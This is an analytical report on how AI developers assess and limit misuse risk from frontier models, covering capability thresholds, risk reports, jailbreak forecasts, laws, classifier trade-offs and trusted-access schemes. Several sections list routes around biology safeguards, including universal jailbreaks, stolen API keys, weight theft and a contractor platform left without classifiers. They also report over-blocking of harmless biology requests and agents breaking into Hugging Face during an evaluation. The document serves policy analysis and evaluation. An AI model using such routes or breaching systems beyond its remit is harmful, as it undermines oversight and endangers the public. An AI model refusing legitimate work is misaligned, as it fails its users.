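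Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a practice company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and they calculated that public access to a model that capable would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). The safeguards in the invented example would fall short by a factor of two.

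Anterola and colleagues describe the $67.9 billion as illustrative. It is not a forecast, because they chose the exposure factors and most of the other inputs themselves. The estimate of $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every later figure rises and falls with it. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which defenders can use AI too. If defenders cancelled out all of the added harm from these attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

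From this, the only conclusion they draw with some confidence is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. That conclusion holds even with a lower estimate of total cybercrime, but it depends on their guesses about how much AI raises the number and success of attacks. Results from a practice network without active defenders are weak evidence for the guess about success.

Researchers could eventually test the calculation against future losses. If it is right, the added harm should already be at least $67.9 billion a year, because anyone can now download a model of this class, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would be an increase of about 14% on $500 billion, much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. Researchers could detect it only by repeating the same surveys of victims every year, and they would still have to separate AI's effect from other changes in crime.

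Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number for biological risk. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare, they point out, that nobody has observed their yearly frequency, their success rate or the harm from a typical success, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. They also found that multiplying the chances of success at each step can understate the risk when a step can be completed in several ways, because the attacker fails only if all of them fail. With three independent routes that each work 5% of the time, the chance of completing the step is about 14%, almost three times what an analyst who considered only one route would estimate.

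Righetti would reply that decision-makers have to act anyway, and that explicit numbers at least show where experts disagree. His calculation supports this by showing how much the result depends on people's willingness to attack, which no test of a model measures. But its estimates of expected deaths range from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so a developer could not use it to prove that its model stays below any limit within that range. Narrowing the range would require estimates of how much AI helps at each physical and hands-on step. Anterola and colleagues report that nobody has yet published a set of such estimates that covers the whole chain of steps, compares attackers with and without AI, and has the agreement of several companies.

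## Thresholds and the decision to release

A developer has to decide whether to release its model even if it cannot confidently calculate the remaining risk. Most large developers rely on capability thresholds and say in advance what they will do once a model reaches one. The decision then depends on whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the promised protections work, which are both easier to determine than how many people the model might kill.

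### From evidence to a duty

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a voluntary policy first published in September 2023. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help with new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, and the people Anthropic has in mind are a well-funded team with recent doctorates from leading universities.

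The duty to add protections can apply even when a developer only cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could give the help described in CB-1, but it could not rule it out, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include the classifiers, customer vetting, bug bounty and weight security described earlier. Anthropic has since applied ASL-3 protections to every model with similar or greater general abilities, which it identifies with cheap automated tests. It reserves expensive trials with people for weaker models, where the results could change its decision.

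By February 2026 Anthropic thought its protected models "potentially" met CB-1. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. The firmer finding changed little in practice because the protections were already in place. Applying protections while the risk is still uncertain will sometimes burden legitimate biologists unnecessarily, but it means the developer doesn't have to prove a danger before guarding against it.

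Anthropic's commitments for when a model crosses a threshold have changed more than the thresholds have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It reasoned that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

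Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It promises to keep protections for CB-1 at least as strong as ASL-3. For CB-2, it promises to extend those protections to a wider range of requests, identify the most worrying paths to a new weapon, and share its findings with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding, because it calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for CB-1 but does not guarantee it.

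Anthropic no longer commits to stopping if a model reaches either weapons threshold. Its remaining promises to delay a model apply to systems that could automate AI research, and they depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to its executives when the company would lose the most by stopping.

### Other developers' thresholds

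OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies. The table uses the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). Some of this wording may be out of date, because Meta has since published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* described earlier, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

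| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training. CB-2: replacing scarce experts on new weapons | No threshold in this policy | ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses at CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
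| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A safety case before release, and stronger security for the weights |
| Meta | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: making one possible that otherwise would not be | The same two levels | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: development stops if Meta cannot reduce the risk |

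OpenAI and Meta might classify the same model differently. OpenAI compared what a novice could do with the model to what he could have done with the tools of 2021, so its High threshold for biology does not rise as other companies release better models. Meta asked whether its model uniquely made a catastrophe possible. A model no better than one already on the market could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Meta's highest one.

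Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, which is surprising given how much it does to guard against them. Mowshowitz calls the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone is unlikely to be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with the risk in practice. Anthropic has put cyber classifiers on Fable 5 anyway, which shows that a developer can protect against a danger without setting a threshold for it, although outsiders then have no published standard to hold the developer to.

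### Anthropic's verdict in February 2026

Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026. It concluded that its models' contribution to the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It reached the same conclusion about the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

For its weaker models, Anthropic relied on their limited abilities, since even someone with full access would gain little. For the stronger ones, it had to rely on safeguards. Its argument started from the estimate, described earlier, that a non-expert would need help for weeks or months. The most likely route to misuse was therefore a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online, which would have been a very serious threat if Anthropic had relied on refusals alone.

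In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of no day when one had been available. The jailbreaks it knew of came from its bug bounty and outside testers, and most appeared to make the model's answers worse.

The forecast was less reassuring than the record. If a jailbreak were available on one day in every five to ten, an attacker working for 20 weeks could use one on 14 to 28 of those 140 days. Someone with a few dozen questions could save them for those days. The attacker would have to notice each new jailbreak before Anthropic fixed the weakness, and might get poor answers, so the gaps would still cause delays. But the argument depends much more on jailbreaks being rare and degrading the model's performance than on their being intermittent.

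Anthropic then went through other ways to get sustained help, and judged each of them less likely:

- **Finding a private jailbreak.** Extensive red-teaming had turned up only a few universal ones. Many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a repair for one might also stop others that nobody had reported.
- **Buying a jailbreak.** The seller would have to find customers who would not claim the bounty themselves, the attacker would have to be one of them, and he would risk detection when he paid.
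- **Abusing an exemption.** An attacker could win approval as a trusted customer or steal one's API key. Anthropic called this "unlikely, though not implausible".
- **Stealing the weights.** The thief could use the model himself or share a version without safeguards. Anthropic thought most attackers would find the theft very hard, and that it would notice a widely shared copy.
- **Asking harmless-looking questions.** Anthropic had designed its classifiers to limit this tactic.

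A large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users exempt from the classifiers, and a few hundred people elsewhere were exempt too. On the US government's secret networks, Anthropic also offered Claude without the classifiers to people with security clearances.

Each of these judgements is plausible, but together they support "very low" only if the list includes every important way of reaching the model. In a footnote, Anthropic also considered the possibility that the classifiers might stop working for a while. It said it would treat such a period as somewhat worse than the release of a universal jailbreak, and expected it to be rare.

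### The route that was missing

When Anthropic examined the commercial exemptions in February 2026, the classifiers had already been off for nine months on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Anthropic corrected this in April, after eleven months, and disclosed it in its next risk report, published on 14 August. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, nearly five times the number who held the commercial exemptions, and they had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. According to The Next Web, most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer at one of the outside firms.

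The review described earlier found no clearly concerning misuse and only a few conversations that might have been dual-use. Anthropic therefore thought the fault was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It still raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low", because the fault made it more likely that there were other faults.

That was the right response. The original verdict was about how likely a catastrophe was given everything that could go wrong, and an access route without safeguards is unsafe even if, by luck, no harm came of it. Anthropic's evidence was also weaker than it had appeared, because with logging also off, the company would have received no alerts from these platforms even if someone had been misusing them.

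Anthropic learned of a second problem with the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models without authorization. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In February it had listed stolen keys as a route to unauthorized access, but it was watching for leaks from customers with exemptions.

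Such lists may be more reliable for weapons than for other AI risks. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's use of a similar list to argue that its models won't cause a catastrophe on their own, because a list of dangers the company has already considered and addressed is little evidence about unexpected ones. He is more open to the approach for weapons, where the steps and bottlenecks may be fixed. The contractor fault shows a limit to this reasoning. The steps for making a weapon may well be fixed, but the ways of reaching a model change whenever a company adds a platform, vendor or setting. Mowshowitz says that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

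An assessor can allow for omissions explicitly. Suppose she puts the yearly risk from each of seven known routes at 1 in 10,000, and thinks there is a 20% chance that she has missed one that is ten times as dangerous (all invented figures). The known routes contribute 7 in 10,000, and the possible missing one adds

0.2 × 10 in 10,000 = 2 in 10,000

The total is 9 in 10,000. The 20% is a guess, but leaving it out assumes it is zero. A developer can also look for missing routes directly by comparing the number of requests its models answered with the number its classifiers checked. On the contractors' platforms, the two numbers would have differed by 133 million.

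### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, to make and use new weapons. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet it, a model must let a team do everything from designing an agent to spreading it without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

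Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. Anthropic also said that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

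In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz replied that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and so weakens the policy. A model might speed up a team's work, or solve a problem that no specialist on the team would have solved, without replacing anybody, and the new wording no longer counts such help. He also objected to the assumption that rare experts are the only bottleneck that matters.

Anthropic's later findings support his view that the change was more than a clarification. In June the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is close to the old threshold's wording. In August, according to The Next Web, it said that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but did not meet the new threshold. Evidence that would probably have met the threshold in April was therefore not enough in August.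 Even if the old wording had always meant "replace a leading specialist", few readers could have known that.

The new definition is still defensible. AI now speeds up almost all intellectual work, so any good model could be said to help a weapons team significantly, just as it helps a vaccine team. If every strong model crosses a threshold, developers can't use it to decide which ones need extra care. "Functionally substitute" is also easier to test, at least in principle, because testers can compare a team that has the model with one that has the specialist.

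The old threshold had been hard to apply from the start. In February Anthropic admitted that it had not worked out in detail what kind of help would matter most for new weapons. Its best evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold came from a trial in which experts with doctorates tried to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule the danger out. But the model passed the lower mark on all six computational biology tests and the upper mark on three. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

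Anthropic also had a reason to want a narrower threshold. In its February report, it warned that blocking every request relevant to new weapons could seriously slow useful research in the life sciences, and it was not sure that society would gain on balance. This concern is legitimate, but it should influence what a developer does after a model crosses the threshold, not where the threshold is set. Anthropic could have kept the old threshold with lighter duties and added the new one above it.

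Mowshowitz accepts that a developer must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since nobody would write strict ones otherwise. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them when they are about to be applied to a model, and would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks after rewriting CB-2. The new wording affected whether Anthropic had to say that it had crossed its own threshold, but it may have made little difference to what users could get, because Anthropic still put strict classifiers on the public version's biology answers.

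The verdicts attached to these thresholds are even looser than the thresholds. Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low" or "low", as Mowshowitz points out. In August it did give some numbers for new weapons, which he reports. It put the chance that a given threat actor would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. It arrived at a range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The ends of that range match these inputs if there are ten threat actors:

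10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 20,000

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 50

The upper figure is 400 times the lower one. Mowshowitz thinks even 1 in 50 is too low, because countries have run secret weapons programmes and laboratories have had accidents. At 0.2% a year, a catastrophe costing $10 trillion would have an expected cost of $20 billion a year, though only the part that AI adds would count against Anthropic. A reader who saw only the word "low" would probably imagine a smaller risk.

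### OpenAI's delay of Astra

That August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had likewise acted on uncertainty with Opus 4, but it responded with stronger protections and released the model on schedule, whereas OpenAI also accepted a delay while its competitors kept working.

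Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model that had definitely reached the Critical level would have needed strong enough safeguards even before release, while OpenAI's own staff and test systems were using it. Delaying the release would therefore not have been enough. This requirement makes sense for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous as soon as it can connect to them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

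The delay did allow time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. When Britain's AI Security Institute turned off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards, the model solved the institute's hardest practice network, so the worry about the Astra models' hacking abilities was well founded.

Not every unreleased model is the result of such a decision. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily, and the company was not slowing development in general.

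### What the law requires

These policies were entirely voluntary until 2025. Lawmakers have since borrowed from them, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and for the European Union's AI Act. The state laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own rules.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks, and decide whether their protections are adequate. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and may not punish staff who raise concerns about serious dangers.

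The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step is clearly misuse, but may therefore fall outside the definition.

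New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue level. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

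The EU regulates the assessment itself in more detail. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which Meta refused to sign. Signatories must consider weapons and cyberattacks in every assessment, define the levels of risk they would find unacceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

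None of these laws sets a capability threshold comparable to CB-2. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could legally make its own thresholds harder to cross. But the laws make it riskier for a company to publish a threshold and then ignore it, or to mislead the public about its safeguards.

### Who can check a developer's judgement

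At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk report is adequate and how to respond to it. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers' models already pose. At least 200 employees can read the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

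Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. Crossing a weapons threshold does not require one. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review of any report, but it did not do so for the August report. The Next Web listed outside review first among the things that could settle the questions that report raised, and Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least ask for one next time.

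When Anthropic does commission a review under these rules, the terms are fairly good. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company. They see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, have 30 days, and can publish their disagreements. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It published one review of the text it had received and another that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's work apparently led to corrections, and the two published reviews show what those corrections concerned.

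In August Anthropic also gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, far more than METR could see. It asked the model whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It found the section it covered largely faithful to the record but too reassuring in one place, and criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They may be useful, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent check on that company.

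Governments can test the safeguards themselves. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the bug bounty. Government testers also don't have to sell the model. But in most cases they depend on developers for early access, and they usually cannot stop a release. The exception so far is the US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which relied on export controls and did not cite any of Anthropic's thresholds.

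Any of these reviewers could have missed the contractor fault. METR was reading about a different risk, and a biologist who read the February section on weapons would have seen a sensible list of routes with no sign that one was missing. The bug bounty participants and the government testers attacked systems whose classifiers were on. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not assess whether the company's conclusions were right. To find such a fault, an auditor would need a complete list of the places where people can use a company's models, and permission to send test requests to each.

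## Weighing harm against benefit

A capability threshold can oblige a developer to add safeguards, but it rarely determines how strict they should be. Stricter safeguards stop more misuse but also block more legitimate work. Because nearly all users are legitimate, even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests can affect many of them.

### Why false positives outnumber offenders

Suppose a million people each hold one session with a model, and 10 of them mean harm (all invented figures). A classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

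offenders stopped = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

legitimate users blocked = 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000

The classifier blocks about 10 offenders and 50,000 legitimate users, so a person reviewing the blocked sessions by hand would read about 5,000 legitimate ones for every malicious one.

The base rate is the share of sessions that are malicious, here 10 in a million. When it is this low, the developer gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few offenders. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would stop only 0.1 more offenders on average, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4% would spare about 10,000 people.

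| Legitimate sessions wrongly blocked | Legitimate users blocked | Blocked per offender stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,050 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 505 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 51 |

The lowest rate is realistic for a narrow subject. Anthropic's best classifier in the January 2026 study would refuse about 0.05% of real traffic. Matching that precision will be much harder for a classifier that has to cover most of biology.

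The table uses a fixed catch rate of 99%, but the easiest way to reduce errors is to block only the more suspicious sessions, which lets more offenders through. Suppose this cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5% and the catch rate from 99% to 90%. The developer spares 45,000 legitimate users and misses 0.9 more offenders. If each wrongful block costs the user $10 in lost time, the change saves $450,000. It is worthwhile unless the expected harm per offender is more than $500,000 (450,000 ÷ 0.9).

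In the earlier example, the model added only $22,000 to the invoice fraudster's expected takings, so the looser setting is better for fraud. In biology, an offender with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster represents $10 million of expected harm, which justifies the stricter setting. A developer can therefore reasonably tolerate many more false positives in biology than in fraud.

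The calculation overstates how well the classifier prevents misuse because it ignores that a blocked offender can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an offender would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Legitimate users have less reason to persist, and many will go to another company.

### Biology on Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic intended to block some of those requests, so this was not a false-positive rate, but if offenders are rare, nearly all the people affected were legitimate users. The effect was also uneven across professions. Most biology and chemistry requests went to a weaker model, so a biologist might have triggered the safeguards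 far more often than a lawyer.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It said it broadened the restrictions because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class did better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

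Users complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests and sometimes stopped a session mid-task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking became a running joke.

In August, Anthropic's rewritten classifier cut biology fallbacks from Fable 5 to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. If users' questions stayed much the same, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Some of those fallbacks had provided a safety margin against jailbreaks, but most of the affected users had asked nothing dangerous.

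Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. The company did not say how many such requests the classifier missed, so outsiders could not weigh the visible benefit to users against any loss of protection.

The remaining restrictions cover some of the model's most valuable uses. Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, so developing a drug often starts with designing a molecule that does this. Anthropic reported that nearly half of the binding proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but it passes such work to an Opus model.

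Anthropic defends the restrictions by arguing that beneficial and harmful research can closely resemble each other. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. This assessment is a weaker argument for a public filter, because a state can set up a plausible front company or retrain a model that anyone can download. The restrictions probably hinder small groups without those options more.

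### Cyber defence and Project Glasswing

Defenders in cybersecurity can use a dangerous ability to remove the danger it creates, but most drug research, though beneficial, does not make a biological attack harder.

Project Glasswing, which has given selected partners early access to Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026, is the largest test of this argument so far. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The model also helped a bank's staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic considered this an undercount because only some partners had answered its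 survey.

Fixing flaws has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The available counts measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Confirmed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Severe flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| Early November | Everything in Anthropic's public ledger, including unchecked findings | 37,966 | 217 |
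| Late November | Flaws Anthropic had identified in 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 |

The first row comes from Anthropic, the second from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the third from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Fixes make up 0.6% of the second count and 12% of the third. The share is lower in the second mainly because that count includes many findings that nobody had yet confirmed.

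VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, regards the ledger as evidence of failure. Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects. It omits the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The ledger is therefore good evidence that volunteers can't keep up, but it doesn't reliably show how well the project as a whole is working.

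Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated six others as low severity. False alarms take time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

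VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That conclusion is less convincing, since the project is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. But the finding does show why a count of flaws is a poor measure of benefit, because fixing a flaw that no attacker would have used prevents no harm.

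The limiting factor is now people's time. In May, a severe flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A volunteer who fixed one flaw every two weeks would need almost four years to fix 100. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Defenders can benefit greatly from a strong model, but so far the clearest gains have gone to organisations with staff to act on what it finds.

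Despite these limits, Anthropic extended the benefit to all Fable 5.1 users in September by letting them look for flaws in source code. It still redirects requests to write exploits, attack a network to test it, or search for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches customers. Allowing searches of source code but not compiled programs favours defenders because a program's owner has the source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. Open-source code is an exception, since attackers can read it too.

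The decision also fits the earlier test results. Mythos 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them, so Anthropic opened up flaw-finding, where its strongest model had little advantage. An attacker could still find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with a downloaded model. But if that model is about as capable as Mythos 5, it could probably have found many of the same flaws, and Fable 5.1 would have added little.

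### Three decision rules

Developers can decide whether a release is acceptable by checking whether its risk is below a fixed ceiling, by comparing its expected harm with its expected benefit, or by counting only the harm it adds to what other models already make possible. These rules can give different answers. For example, a developer might be considering a model that designs drugs, a novelty chatbot, and a close copy of a hacking model that a rival already sells. All the figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

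| Model | Harm people do with it | Harm it adds | Benefit it adds | Total harm below 10? | Benefit above harm? | Added harm below 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug designer | 30 | 30 | 500 | No | Yes | No |
| Novelty chatbot | 5 | 5 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copied hacking model | 400 | 5 | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The safety case that Clymer and colleagues proposed sets a fixed ceiling on harm, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its popularity. But a ceiling of $10 million rules out the drug designer, which does far more good than harm, and allows the chatbot, which does more harm than good. A ceiling for each model also doesn't limit the total, since twenty models just below it could together do almost $200 million of harm.

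Weighing expected harm against expected benefit gives the most sensible answer in all three cases, provided that the estimates are right. For catastrophes, they may be badly wrong. Under Anthropic's August estimate for new weapons, the expected loss from a $10 trillion disaster would be anywhere from $50 million to $20 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented the whole loss but cost science $1 billion a year would be well worth it at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

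The people who gain from a release may also differ from those who bear the risk, and the developer weighing the two is among those who gain. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but the value of a company's future influence is very hard to measure, and any developer that believes its own influence is good could make the same argument.

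In the same report, Anthropic doubted that blocking every request relevant to new weapons would pass such a test, but four months later it launched Fable 5 with most of biology blocked. The two positions are compatible because Fable 5 was a more capable model, its users still got answers from Opus, and Anthropic planned to give some researchers fuller access. The change shows that whether a block passes the test depends heavily on what a blocked user can do instead.

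A rule that considers only marginal risk allows the release of the copied hacking model, because withholding it would prevent little harm while the rival's remained on sale. This reasoning fails when two developers finish similar models at the same time. Each can assume that the other will release, conclude that its own model adds almost nothing, and go ahead. People then do $400 million of harm, and neither developer counts any of it as its own.

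Developers can also apply the rule inconsistently. Suppose customers would get $200 million of value from the copied model, but could already get $198 million of that from the rival. If the developer compares the added harm of $5 million with the total benefit of $200 million, release looks like an easy decision. But the added benefit is only $2 million, which is less than the added harm, so the developer should not release the model.

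Anthropic reports absolute as well as marginal risk. This makes it harder to hide a large total risk by reporting only a small increase, but it doesn't settle which figure should decide a release. Fraud and most hacking happen often enough to measure, so comparing added harm with added benefit is probably the best rule for them. For rare catastrophes, a limit on risk is safer, even though nobody can calculate the risk precisely, because a developer weighing harm against benefit can justify almost any release by choosing its assumptions.

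### Trusted access

Trusted access reduces the burden of strict safeguards, and it can also reject fewer legitimate people per offender stopped than a classifier that screens everyone. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and the checks reject 9 of the 10 and a tenth of the rest. The developer turns away 111 legitimate applicants for each offender it rejects, compared with 5,050 blocked users per offender in the first example, mainly because malicious people make up a larger share of the applicants. However, the offender who passes gets much more than one unblocked answer.

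Anthropic runs two such schemes, which give approved users access to its Mythos models and looser safeguards on some other models. The cybersecurity scheme has had three levels since October, when Anthropic announced them in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and its test results come from The Hacker News.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
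|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |
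| Test tasks blocked on Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Not reported |

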